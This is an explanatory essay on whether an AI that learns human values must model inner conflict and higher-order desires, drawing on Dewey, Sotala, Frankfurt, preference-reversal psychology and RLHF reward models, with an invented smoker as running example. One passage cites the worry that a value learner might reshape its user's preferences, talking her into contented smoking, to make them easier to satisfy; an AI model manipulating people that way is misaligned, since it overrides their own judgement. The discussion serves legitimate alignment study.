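# Whether an AI that learns human values must model inner conflict, higher-order desires and how people resolve them

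## What the question asks

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which an AI infers what a person wants and acts on that, instead of pursuing a goal its designers fixed in advance. It can draw on the person's behaviour, their statements or their corrections of the AI. The approach appeals to researchers because good goals are hard to write down. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of a superintelligent system whose only task is to cure cancer. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. A system that had learned what its operators care about would avoid such plans even if nobody had thought to forbid them.

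An AI needs some model of a person to infer what that person wants. People are hard to model because they want things they wish they did not want, and they approve of a choice in one setting and condemn it in another. Researchers disagree about whether the model must include these conflicts, people's preferences about their own preferences, and the process by which people reach a settled view. The question concerns the values of one person, and combining the values of many people is a separate problem.

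### From uncertain goals to a model of the person

An early formal design comes from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome one number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Dewey's value learner starts out not knowing which utility function is the right one. It spreads probability over many candidates and shifts that probability as observations come in. For each action a that is open to it, the agent computes

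value(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h)

and takes the action with the highest value. Here h stands for a possible history of the agent's actions and observations, and u for a candidate utility function. P(h | a) is the chance of that history if the agent takes the action, P(u | h) is the probability the agent would give the candidate after living through that history, and u(h) is the candidate's score for it.

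The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can deliver a customer's sandwich to the office or to the customer's home. Suppose the drone assigns a 60 percent probability to "wants it at the office" and 40 percent to "wants it at home", and that the right place scores 1 and the wrong place 0. Flying straight to the office has an expected score of 0.6. If the drone can ask first, and the delay subtracts 0.1, asking has an expected score of 0.9, because in every future where the customer has answered, the probability has moved to the correct function. The rule itself therefore leads the drone to seek information before delivering.

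The designers still have to tell such an agent what counts as evidence about the utility function, because Dewey's rule does not specify it. Soares, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, described the broader problem of building a machine that can "reliably learn what to value and to act as its operators intended". One method is to train the system on outcomes that people have labelled good or bad, but these examples can omit cases that matter. A system trained on examples of happy people might come to value puppets that imitate happiness, because nobody included such puppets and labelled them worthless.

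Soares's other method is to treat part of the AI's world model as a "model of the operator" and write explicit rules for extracting preferences from it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, is one version of this. A model of the person lets the AI answer questions that no label covers. An AI that understands people well enough could work out that they care whether a smiling figure has a brain, and care much less about the breeze nearby. The difficulty is then in writing the extraction rules, which must handle contradictions because Soares describes human preferences as "complex, multi-faceted, and often contradictory".

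Ana, an invented person, smokes on 24 of 30 days and has paid for a course to quit. She tells her doctor she wants to stop, but she tells her friends that smoking is worth it. An AI that orders her shopping has to decide whether to buy cigarettes.

Dewey's rule works well when the AI is uncertain about a person. The AI can find out where the sandwich should go by asking once. But Ana gives one answer in the doctor's office and another among her friends, and asking her more often will not push the probability towards a single answer that holds in both places. A utility function could take the setting into account, since Dewey's functions score whole histories, but the designer would still have to say which setting's answer to use for a purchase that affects Ana in all of them.

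### Sotala's sixth requirement

Kaj Sotala, in *Desiderata for a model of human values* (2015), objected that Dewey's definition gives no criterion for judging whether a candidate utility function is correct. Sotala thought a clearer idea of human values had to come first, and listed eight things that a model of one individual's values should do:

1. Be useful for AI safety engineering, for instance by letting an AI check whether its model of someone's values is correct.
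2. Be psychologically realistic.
3. Make predictions specific enough to test.
4. Explain how values drive behaviour, in enough detail to simulate an agent that has them.
5. Fit with existing theories in fields such as moral psychology, neuroscience and behavioural economics.
6. Represent internal conflicts and higher-order desires.
7. Represent values that change, and predict how they would change.
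8. Extend existing values to new situations, as American law did when aircraft forced it to limit a landowner's claim to the air above the land.

The sixth requirement covers people who endorse contradictory values in different situations, and people who struggle to behave as they would like to. Sotala wants a model to capture such conflicts and also "the way that people resolve them". Capturing the resolution requires a good deal more than capturing the conflict. A list of Ana's contradictory statements would record her conflict, but not how she might settle it.

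Sotala then applied the list to a 2015 design by Eren Sezener, the only proposal for a model of human values in AI safety that Sotala knew of. The design treats a person as an agent maximising a sum of rewards. Sotala concluded that it seems to implicitly exclude internal conflict, because a single reward function assigns one reward to each observation.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives a revised list, this time with a motivation for each requirement. The sixth motivation stops mid-sentence, after "if a human is conflicted between different values," and the next page begins with the seventh requirement. Readers have to reconstruct the argument, with help from other parts of the paper.

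An AI that acts for someone has to rank outcomes, but Sotala points out that there is no theoretical reason to expect a person's values to yield a consistent ranking. When they don't, the evidence supports several rankings. A model that can't represent conflict will still produce one, and which one it produces depends on what evidence the designers happened to collect and how much of it. For Ana, there are thirty days of smoking records against one payment and some remarks. The model gives the records more weight because there are more of them, although nobody, including Ana, decided that frequency should settle the matter. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that collapsing several layers of preference into one objective favours the signals that are easiest to observe or optimise.

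The ranking can also be wrong. Sotala cites a task called "Less Is More", in which a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receives the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule, so they get two. A model that infers preferences directly from choices would rank two treats above five for these children.

The case for also modelling how people resolve their conflicts is that the AI might otherwise change the person to remove the conflict. Soares warns that a system may rate highly any action that makes its operator's preferences easier to satisfy. Such a system could talk Ana into being a contented smoker or make her loathe cigarettes, and either would leave her with consistent preferences. To reject these options, the AI needs some idea of what would count as Ana settling the question herself. This is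 a good reason for the AI to notice the conflict and have a policy for it, but a weaker reason for it to work out the answer, since it could also ask Ana.

### Frankfurt's addicts

Sotala's example of a higher-order desire is a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. The example comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) defines a first-order desire as a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have or not have some desire. The addict's desire for the drug is first-order, and the desire not to want it is second-order. Writers on value learning more often call these first-order and higher-order preferences.

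Frankfurt also defines a narrower notion, the second-order volition. A person's "will", in his usage, is the desire that actually moves them to act, and they have a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be their will. His example of a second-order desire without a second-order volition is a physician who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand the patients better. The physician does not want to act on the craving and may take precautions against ever doing so.

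Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same physiological condition, all of whom take the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take it and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. He tries everything he can think of to resist, but fails. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires but has no preference about which one wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded.

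A record of doses could look the same for all three. *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies this point to recommender systems, the software that selects what people see online, and argues that behaviour is a poor indicator of second-order desires. How poor an indicator it is depends on which behaviour the system records. A system that logs only consumption would miss the unwilling addict's struggle and Ana's payment for the course, although both are behaviour too.

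The facts about Ana still don't settle what higher-order preferences she has. When she tells her doctor she wants to stop, she may be reporting a first-order preference for not smoking, held for health reasons. She has a second-order volition only if she also wants that preference, rather than the craving, to determine what she does. The course is consistent with her having or lacking that volition.

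Second-order volitions need not be wise or moral. Frankfurt allows that people can form them capriciously, and that second-order desires can conflict, leaving a person with possibly no settled preference about which first-order desire to act on. Philosophers dispute whether higher-order preferences carry any special authority, and Frankfurt modified his account many times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*.

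### Four kinds of conflict

"Conflict" covers at least four situations, and they make different demands on a model.

The mildest kind of inner conflict is a trade-off between two goods, as when someone takes on extra work to support a family and has less time to spend with them. A utility function can represent this by giving each good a weight and comparing the options. Some conflicts are harder to classify. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Sotala's 2016 work, describes a person with conflicting preferences about studying for an exam. The summary suggests that the choice may depend on psychological dynamics that vary with context, and not on a comparison of two numbers, even though the conflict looks like a trade-off.

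Inner conflict can unfold over time, as when a person makes a plan and drops it once temptation is near. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) cites a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix, which found that the order in which customers watched films differed from their queues. The paper's own model gives each user two utility functions, one for true preferences and one for actual choices. Ana would fit this description if she signed up for the course on a calm afternoon and smoked when someone offered her a cigarette.

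People can also endorse one of their own preferences in one setting and reject it in another, without any failure of self-control. Endorsing a preference means approving of having it or of acting on it. Ana may be sincere with both her doctor and her friends, even though her judgement about smoking changes between the two conversations. In a case of temptation, by contrast, a person can act against a judgement that hasn't changed.

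In the remaining kind of inner conflict, a higher-order preference opposes a first-order one. An unwilling addict, for example, wants to smoke but also wants not to have that desire. A model that lists only preferences over outcomes such as "smokes" and "does not smoke" cannot represent the higher-order preference, because that preference is about another preference.

These kinds overlap, and Ana's 24 days are compatible with all of them. The diagnosis changes what a helpful AI would do. If Ana is making a trade-off, the AI should probably buy the cigarettes. If she is giving in to temptation, she may prefer that it keep them out of the house.

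### Three meanings of "represent"

Much of the disagreement also turns on what it means for an AI to represent a conflict.

In the most demanding sense, modeling inner conflict means having a separate component for it. *Recommendation and Temptation*, for example, uses two utility functions, so a designer can identify the one that represents the user's true preferences and instruct the system to serve it. *Constructive Alignment* proposes keeping a running total of the conflict between a person's layers of preference and limiting how much conflict the system may cause over time. People can inspect components like these, but the designer has to choose them in advance and may choose badly.

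A trained system might instead have this capacity without a component labelled for it. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Sotala's list, suggested letting the AI learn the structure of human values as part of a general model of the world. The hard part would then be specifying which pieces of that model are the person's values. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing, for example, may be able to describe Ana's ambivalence well, even if nothing in its fine-tuning rewarded it for acting on that description. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises the current methods of fine-tuning language models on human preferences for treating those preferences as homogeneous and static.

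In the weakest sense, the model only has to predict the same behaviour. A program that gives Ana an 80 percent chance of smoking tomorrow fits her record of smoking on 24 days in 30, and it contains no conflict. Sotala concedes a related point to Sezener, that a sufficiently complex reward function could represent the final output of several valuation systems in the brain. That may be enough for forecasting, but not when the AI intervenes. If it threw away Ana's cigarettes, it couldn't tell from the 80 percent figure whether she would be grateful or furious, which depends on how her preferences bear on one another.

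Sotala's list requires more than matching behaviour, because the fourth requirement includes an account of how values produce behaviour and the sixth includes an account of how people resolve their conflicts. Neither requires the designer to build a component that contains the account. A system that learned both accounts unaided could meet these requirements, provided someone could find out that it had learned them.

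## Why people endorse contradictory values in different settings

Ana gives her doctor one answer about smoking and her friends another. An AI that learns from her needs some idea of why her answers differ before it can decide how to use them. She may be misreporting a settled preference, may hold two values that come to mind at different times, or may be making up her mind afresh in each conversation. Psychologists have studied such contradictions for decades, and some of their findings are much better supported than others.

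### The same choice in two descriptions

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 students read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain programme. Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in preference that comes from a change in description.

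The result has held up very well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated 13 psychological effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, and ten replicated consistently. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that the framing effect in that project was about 0.6 standard deviations, and that a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found nearly the same size. However, the original gap of 50 percentage points was unusually large. In a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies with similar problems, 63 percent chose the certain option when they read about gains and 41 percent when they read about losses.

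Part of the gap comes from incomplete wording. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean "at least 200". DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this with 1,697 American adults. With the usual wording, the share choosing the gamble differed by 24 percentage points between the two frames. When every description covered both the good and the bad outcomes, the difference fell to 10 points. Some of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from how people understood the options, but a smaller framing effect remains when they have full information.

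These comparisons are between groups, and DeKay warns against assuming that such results hold for individuals. Tversky and Kahneman report in a note that they also ran one test on the same people. They asked 205 participants about two versions of the same choice, between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45. One version stated those odds directly. The other was a two-stage game with a 75 percent chance of ending at the first stage, so the $30 looked certain to anyone who imagined reaching the second. By their counts, 104 people contradicted themselves. Of these, 83 chose the $30 in the two-stage game and the $45 in the plain version, while 21 did the reverse. Random slips can't explain this imbalance, because they would have produced about as many reversals in each direction.

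People find some contradictions easy to repair. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two monetary choices together, and 73 percent picked a pair of options that combined to give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent picked the pair that, at the same odds, would win $250 or lose $750, which is a larger gain and a smaller loss. When the researchers showed another 86 people the combined odds and amounts for each pair, all 86 chose the better one.

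The disease problem has no such obvious fix. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people would like their preferences not to depend on the problem's wording, but they are often unsure which preference to give up. That wish is a higher-order preference, and it doesn't favour either answer.

### Acting against a known preference

In the "Less Is More" task, children receive the tray of treats they don't point at. The contradiction is between what they want and what they do. In *Less Is More*, Carlson and colleagues (2005) tested 46 three-year-olds and 55 four-year-olds. All the children preferred five treats to two. About 90 percent stated the rule correctly when first asked, and the rest did after being corrected.

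Over 16 trials, the youngest three-year-olds pointed at the smaller tray, which won them the larger reward, 49 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the oldest four-year-olds. Some three-year-olds mostly succeeded and others mostly failed, which their average doesn't show. A system that pooled their choices would infer that young children don't care how many treats they get.

The second study, with 128 three-year-olds, again found a 49 percent success rate with real treats. The rate rose to 69 percent when a picture of a mouse stood for the small reward and a picture of an elephant for the large one. The pictures made it easier for the children to act on their existing preference for five treats, without giving them a new reason to want five.

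Adults can also pursue things that don't please them. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the motivational pull towards it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) apply this distinction to drugs. In their theory, certain dopamine systems produce the wanting but not the pleasure. Drugs can make these systems oversensitive for a long time in vulnerable people, who may then crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more. Berridge and Aldridge (2008) similarly argue that a cue can raise "decision utility", which governs what a person pursues, without raising "experienced utility", the pleasure of having it. For example, the smell of smoke could make Ana reach for a cigarette that she barely enjoys.

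An experiment by Tindell and colleagues, summarised in MindBlog's *"Wanting" what was never "liked"* (2009), showed how quickly wanting can change. Neurons in the rats' ventral pallidum, a brain region involved in reward, fired at a cue for sugar but not at a cue for an intensely salty taste that the rats disliked. The researchers then depleted the rats' bodies of salt for the first time. The neurons now fired at the salt cue, even though the rats had not yet tasted salt in that state and so could not have learned that they would enjoy it.

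This experiment supports a narrower conclusion than writers on value learning sometimes draw. Salt depletion raises both wanting and liking, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) notes, so the two don't conflict. A rat that wants salt only when it needs it isn't in conflict either. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) later confirmed that the body's state matters, finding that the taste of salt lowered the activity of dopamine neurons in well-supplied rats and raised it in depleted ones. But *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models this interaction with a single learning agent, whose drive depends on how far the body is from balance. The case for separate systems rests more on addiction research and on interventions that, as Sotala points out, suppress wanting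 without affecting liking, or the reverse.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles and half rated current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight terrorism. They had stuck a slip of paper over part of the first page. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip came off and exposed a new set of statements, some with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the state ought to be forbidden from monitoring email now appeared to have agreed that it ought to be permitted.

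Participants then read three of their answers aloud and explained them, though two of the three had been reversed. They noticed only about 47 percent of the reversals, even counting those they said afterwards they had suspected, and 69 percent of participants missed at least one. Independent raters who read the transcripts without knowing the original ratings agreed that 53 percent of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

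Participants missed reversals even of strong opinions. The average missed reversal moved their rating by 4.4 points, and they missed almost a third of the reversals where they had marked a 1 or a 9, the ends of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals. Politically active participants were more likely to notice a reversal immediately if they had rated current issues than if they had rated general principles.

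Researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness" and have found it in several other tasks. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) describes the first experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and sometimes received the photograph they had rejected. They missed 87 percent of these swaps when they happened. Hall and colleagues also found the effect with jam and tea. The moral survey is one study of 160 people, so its exact percentages are less certain than those for framing.

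### Identities and everyday desires

Ana's two conversations differ in her role as well as their wording, since she is a patient in one and a friend in the other. In *The Conflicting Choices of Alternating Selves*, LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk (2010) studied how people choose when one of their identities is salient, meaning at the front of their mind. For example, they might bring to mind a student's identity as a scholar or as a socialite before offering a choice. People's choices tended to shift towards the values associated with the salient identity.

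This experiment is the closest to Ana's situation, but it used a brief reminder to shift people's values, and two of the three effects that failed to replicate consistently in Klein and colleagues' project also relied on such reminders. Exposure to a flag did not make people more conservative, and exposure to money did not make them more supportive of the existing social system. The project didn't test identity, and asking someone about a role they occupy every day is a stronger reminder than showing them a flag. Still, the identity findings deserve less confidence than the framing effect.

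*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister, Förster and colleagues, 2012) measured how often people experience conflict outside the laboratory. For a week, 205 adults carried beepers and reported any desire they had when the beeper went off. They described 7,827 desires, and just under half conflicted at least somewhat with another goal. People acted on about 70 percent of the desires they didn't try to resist and about 17 percent of those they tried to resist.

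The study gives some support to both sides of the dispute about value learning. More than half of the desires caused no conflict, so a simple model of the person would often be enough. But conflict was common enough that an AI with access to someone's whole day would encounter it repeatedly. Hyperbolic discounting, in which people give disproportionate weight to immediate rewards, may explain many of these conflicts. The reports leave out any conflict the person didn't notice, including conflict caused by framing.

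### One preference, badly reported

One explanation for these contradictions is that people have stable preferences but make errors when they report them or act on them. If so, contradictions should shrink when people have clear information and good reason to take care, and people who see both of their answers should reject one. DeKay's full descriptions fit the first prediction. The monetary choices fit the second, since everyone chose the better pair once they could see the totals. But real money helps less than this explanation would suggest. When Tversky and Kahneman played out a smaller version of the gambles for cash, 60 percent of 126 people still chose the inferior pair.

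If this explanation is right, a value learner should treat each answer as a noisy measurement of one quantity. Averaging only removes errors that cancel out, so the learner should correct for known biases before it averages the answers, and it should give more weight to the careful ones. Across the two original disease groups, about 47 percent of people chose the certain programme, which suggests near-indifference between the two. That is a good estimate if the two descriptions pushed people equally far in opposite directions, but we can't tell from the choices alone whether they did.

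A person may also have a settled view but adapt what they say to the listener. Ana might tell her doctor what she thinks doctors want to hear. If so, her statements should change with the audience, while her private opinions and unobserved behaviour stay the same. This explanation doesn't account for the framing effect, because both groups of students answered the same kind of questionnaire in a classroom. It might account for some of the choice blindness, if participants found it less embarrassing to defend a wrong answer than to admit a mistake. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by staying neutral and making corrections easy, and they report that participants seemed genuinely surprised when they learned of the trick. Neither experiment varied the listener, so neither shows how much the audience matters in a case like Ana's.

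If Ana is adapting to her listeners, averaging what she says in different settings would be a mistake, because the result would depend on how often she talks to each listener. A value learner should instead estimate what she gains by pleasing each audience, and rely most on what she says and does in private. It would also have to count itself as an audience, since Ana may try to please a health-conscious assistant, as she might her doctor, by saying she wants to quit.

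### More than one source of value

If separate systems in the brain assign value, it should be possible to change one valuation without changing the other. Cravings should flare up near a cue and fade when it is gone, and people should sometimes work hard for things they don't enjoy. Economists' formal models of several selves capture similar patterns. A value learner should then identify which system produced each piece of evidence. If Ana buys cigarettes after smelling smoke, that is evidence that she wants them, while her account of how smoking felt is evidence of whether she likes it.

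The AI would still have to decide which kind of evidence to follow. Sotala favours liking, because wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion, but calls this a preliminary conjecture. Tversky and Kahneman similarly suggest that people facing a hard decision ask how they will feel about the outcome instead of what they want now. Neither rule follows from neuroscience. Someone who cares for a dying parent may get little pleasure from it and still endorse it completely. A designer who tells the AI to serve liking is making a normative assumption about what counts as a person's preference, which behaviour can't confirm.

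Separate systems also don't explain Ana's two conversations well. Her remark to her friends could be a rationalised craving, but it could equally be a considered judgement that the pleasure and company are worth the risk. In that case, she may simply hold several values and be unable to attend to all of them at once. She thinks of her health at the doctor's office and of companionship on an evening out.

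This explanation predicts that her answers will vary regularly with the setting, each returning when its setting does. If she sees both answers together, she should stand by the reasons for both, whereas someone who had made an error should disown one answer. The identity experiments fit this pattern, and so does people's uncertainty about which answer to the disease problem to abandon. Plural values could also explain why participants in the moral survey argued so fluently for the other side, since many people care about both privacy and security. But plural values don't explain why participants failed to notice that their own rating had changed.

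A value learner based on this explanation should keep both of Ana's values and record what prompts her to endorse each one. The setting is evidence of which considerations she has in mind, and correcting for it as a bias would discard that evidence.

### Answers that the question creates

In each explanation so far, Ana has at least one preference before anyone asks. Many decision researchers think that people often construct a preference only when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. If so, their answers should depend on how they are asked. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people's expressed preferences change with whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, and that survey answers change with the order of the questions.

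Constructed preferences can also last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) cites studies in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, and according to *Constructive Alignment* this happens mostly when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. Hall and colleagues suspect that some of the views their participants defended would have persisted if nobody had told them their answers had been reversed. Their experiment is hard to reconcile with Jonathan Haidt's account of moral judgement, in which intuition comes first and reasons follow, because on that account the reversed answers should have felt wrong.

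If people construct their preferences when asked, collecting more data doesn't solve the problem for a value learner. A thousand ratings and a thousand choices might each give a stable result, and the two results might differ, with no hidden preference to show which is correct. The designer has to choose a method of asking and justify it, and the AI has to avoid questions that push Ana towards an answer. The AI should also record how it obtained each answer, so that it doesn't mistake a preference its questions created for one she already had.

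People may simply have no settled opinion and answer only because someone asked. Contradictions should then be common on topics they have barely considered and rare on those they have thought through. The construction view doesn't predict this difference, since people may also construct their preferences about familiar and important matters. The moral survey partly supports the no-opinion explanation. Participants with more extreme ratings noticed more of the reversals but still missed many. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that half of all Swedes have no articulated view on the most prominent moral issues of the day.

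If Ana had no opinion, the AI would learn very little from her answers. It should stay uncertain, avoid actions that are hard to reverse, and ask only when a decision requires it. But Ana probably does have an opinion, since people rarely pay for a course to quit something they have no opinion about. Users are more likely to have no opinion on the many small questions an assistant might ask, such as which of two unfamiliar charities they prefer.

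### What happens to Ana's answers

The choice of explanation can change what the AI does with the same data. Suppose it asks Ana ten times whether it should buy cigarettes, on a scale from −5 (definitely not) to +5 (definitely). She answers −4 the five times it asks after a visit to her doctor and +2 the five times it asks after an evening with friends, for an average of −1.

If Ana has one stable preference, and the two settings distort her answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, then −1 is the right estimate. She would slightly prefer not to have the cigarettes, so the AI should leave them off the order. If a discount made the purchase 2 points more attractive, the estimate would rise to +1 and the AI should buy them.

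If she holds two values, the average of −1 describes neither of them. The discount would move her answers to −2 after the doctor and +4 after the evening out, so one of her values would still oppose the purchase. An AI that had kept only the average, now +1, would buy the cigarettes and treat the decision as settled. It would also have lost the information that company made smoking attractive to her. An AI that had recorded both values could suggest dinner with the same friends somewhere that doesn't allow smoking, which might suit her in either frame of mind.

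The average also depends on when the AI asks. If eight of the ten answers had followed evenings with friends and two had followed visits to the doctor, the average would be +0.8, and the AI would buy the cigarettes without any discount. Under the error explanation, the AI can correct for this by averaging within each setting first and then across the two, which brings the estimate back to −1. Under plural values, that method is no better justified than another weighting, because giving the two settings equal weight is a decision about how much health and company should matter to Ana.

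Ana's ten answers can't settle which explanation is right. We would expect two tight clusters if she held two values, but also if she had one preference and two biases, or a habit of agreeing with whoever she had just seen. The clusters are evidence only against the idea that she answers at random. The AI could learn more by asking her in private at a neutral time, or by showing her both answers and seeing whether she disowns one. Given what happened in the park, the second test needs care, because Ana may well defend an answer as her own even if the AI recorded it wrongly.

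## The view that one utility function is enough

Ana's contradictory answers are compatible with a single utility function, because the outcomes it scores can include where she is, whom she is with, what she did last week and how she feels. A designer can therefore treat much of the apparent conflict as pluses and minuses added up within the function, and the rest as errors in acting on it.

### What one function can contain

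Suppose Ana's utility for a cigarette is 3 points if it brings company, plus 2 for pleasure, minus 4 for harm to her health. With friends who smoke, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = +1, so she should smoke. Alone at home, she gets no company, so the total is 2 − 4 = −2 and she should not. The best action changes with the situation while the weights stay the same, so Ana has nothing to be conflicted about.

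Engineers already build functions like this. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) teaches a robot how much a person cares about a feature, such as the robot's distance from the stove, when the stove is on and when it is off. Seven of twelve participants described the same general preference about the stove, and five had their own variations. One user still wanted the robot to avoid the space directly above the stove when the stove was off.

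The function can also depend on the state of the person's body and mind, just as a single drive towards bodily balance can explain the behaviour of the salt-depleted rats. The designer can handle some higher-order preferences in a similar way. If Ana wishes she had no cravings, the designer can lower the utility of every outcome in which she has one.

A single function also has a practical advantage, because the AI must eventually either buy the cigarettes or leave them out, and it can use one ranking to decide. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could pay a small fee for each of three swaps and end up with what it had at the start. Defenders of the single function can accept that people have circular preferences and still want the AI's objective to be free of them.

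But a utility function that can depend on anything can fit any behavior. A designer could give 1 point to whatever Ana did each day and 0 to everything else. That function would match her record perfectly and give no guidance about tomorrow. The designer needs some reason beyond fit to prefer one function over another.

### Sezener's search for a simple program

*Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) proposes a general framework for estimating a person's values from their behaviour, and favours simpler candidates. As Sotala describes the design, it divides a person into a mechanism that generates rewards and a mechanism that makes decisions, either of which can be arbitrarily complex. The AI watches the person's actions, searches for the program that produces the rewards they are maximising, and treats whatever that program rewards as the person's values.

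The search starts from Solomonoff's universal prior, which roughly halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. A program 10 bits longer than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The AI then shifts weight towards programs that fit the person's actions. The prior counts against the trivial function above, because a list of everything Ana did takes more bits than a short rule about nicotine and health. No computer can run the search exactly, since it covers every possible program, but the design shows what a learner with unlimited computing power might do.

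Sotala credited the design with being able to represent any value that a program can express, differences between people, and rewards that change over time for the same observation. However, Sotala found the proposal too general to make new predictions, and saw no obvious way for it to extend a person's values to new situations unless the estimated function happened to generalise as the person would.

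Sotala's main worry was that simplicity alone might not lead the search to the right program. Sotala allowed that the right model of the decision mechanism might represent internal conflict, even though a single reward function seems to exclude it. But a search for short programs is unlikely to find that model if a simpler one fits the actions equally well. In Ana's case, a program that predicts she smokes on four days in five is shorter than one in which a craving overrides her wish to quit.

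### How reward models score Ana's choices

Chatbot developers use a more practical version of the single function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies as a standard model of choice between two options. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two options, then

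P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The probability of choosing a over b depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 means a 50 percent chance of choosing a, a gap of 1 means 73 percent, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. The gap equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing a divided by the probability of choosing b. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

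Suppose Ana repeatedly compares a plan to quit with a plan to keep smoking. She favours quitting in 90 percent of the comparisons she makes after seeing her doctor and 30 percent of those she makes after an evening with friends. Fitting each setting separately would give utility gaps of about +2.20 and −0.85. If the AI pools equal numbers of comparisons from each setting and doesn't record which setting they came from, Ana favours quitting in 60 percent of the pooled data. The best single gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which describes a mild preference for quitting that Ana has in neither setting.

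As with the average of her ratings, the result depends on how many answers come from each setting:

| Share of comparisons made after the doctor | Overall share favouring quitting | Fitted gap | Plan with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | +1.27 | quit |
| 50% | 60% | +0.41 | quit |
| 33⅓% | 50% | 0 | tie |
| 20% | 42% | −0.32 | keep smoking |

More data would make these estimates more precise, but the choice of mix would be just as arbitrary. Some developers drop the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, but the economics survey notes that this method has the same problem.

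A reward model can predict choices better if its input includes the setting. Most reward models score a response together with the prompt, so if Ana's messages revealed where she had been, the model could learn both gaps and predict her choices well in each place. The designer would still have to choose one gap for the weekly shopping order.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of what happens when the reward model is not given the setting. It defines hidden context as anything that affects a person's comparisons but is not an input to the reward model. This includes who is answering, the day of the week, the criterion they had in mind and passing errors of judgement. The account therefore applies to one person whose answers vary as well as to a group of people.

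They prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks the options by their Borda count if comparisons are unlimited and spread evenly over all pairs, and the scores are unrestricted. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that it beats another. Here the voters are Ana's different frames of mind.

Suppose the AI can order a pack of cigarettes, nicotine gum or neither. After seeing her doctor, Ana ranks "neither" first, then gum, then cigarettes. After an evening with friends, she ranks cigarettes first, then "neither", then gum. If 60 percent of the comparisons follow evenings with friends, cigarettes beat each alternative 60 percent of the time, so their Borda count is 0.6. "Neither" beats cigarettes 40 percent of the time and gum every time, so its count is 0.7. The reward model therefore puts "neither" first, although it would put cigarettes first if gum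 were not an option.

Adding gum reverses the order of the other two products, even though Ana never ranks it first. Cigarettes also win every head-to-head comparison but lose overall. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this failure of the Borda rule. The result comes from the list of products, not from anything Ana has concluded about smoking, though some people will welcome it for her health.

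Comparisons also lose information about how much Ana cares. Suppose the AI collects ten of her earlier ratings for buying cigarettes, four of −4 after seeing the doctor and six of +2 after seeing friends. They average −0.4, so the AI should not buy. If Ana had only answered "buy" or "don't buy", the AI would have recorded six answers for buying and four against. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary regression on numerical ratings recovers the average utility across hidden contexts, but that no deterministic method can always recover even the order in which that average ranks the options from comparisons alone.

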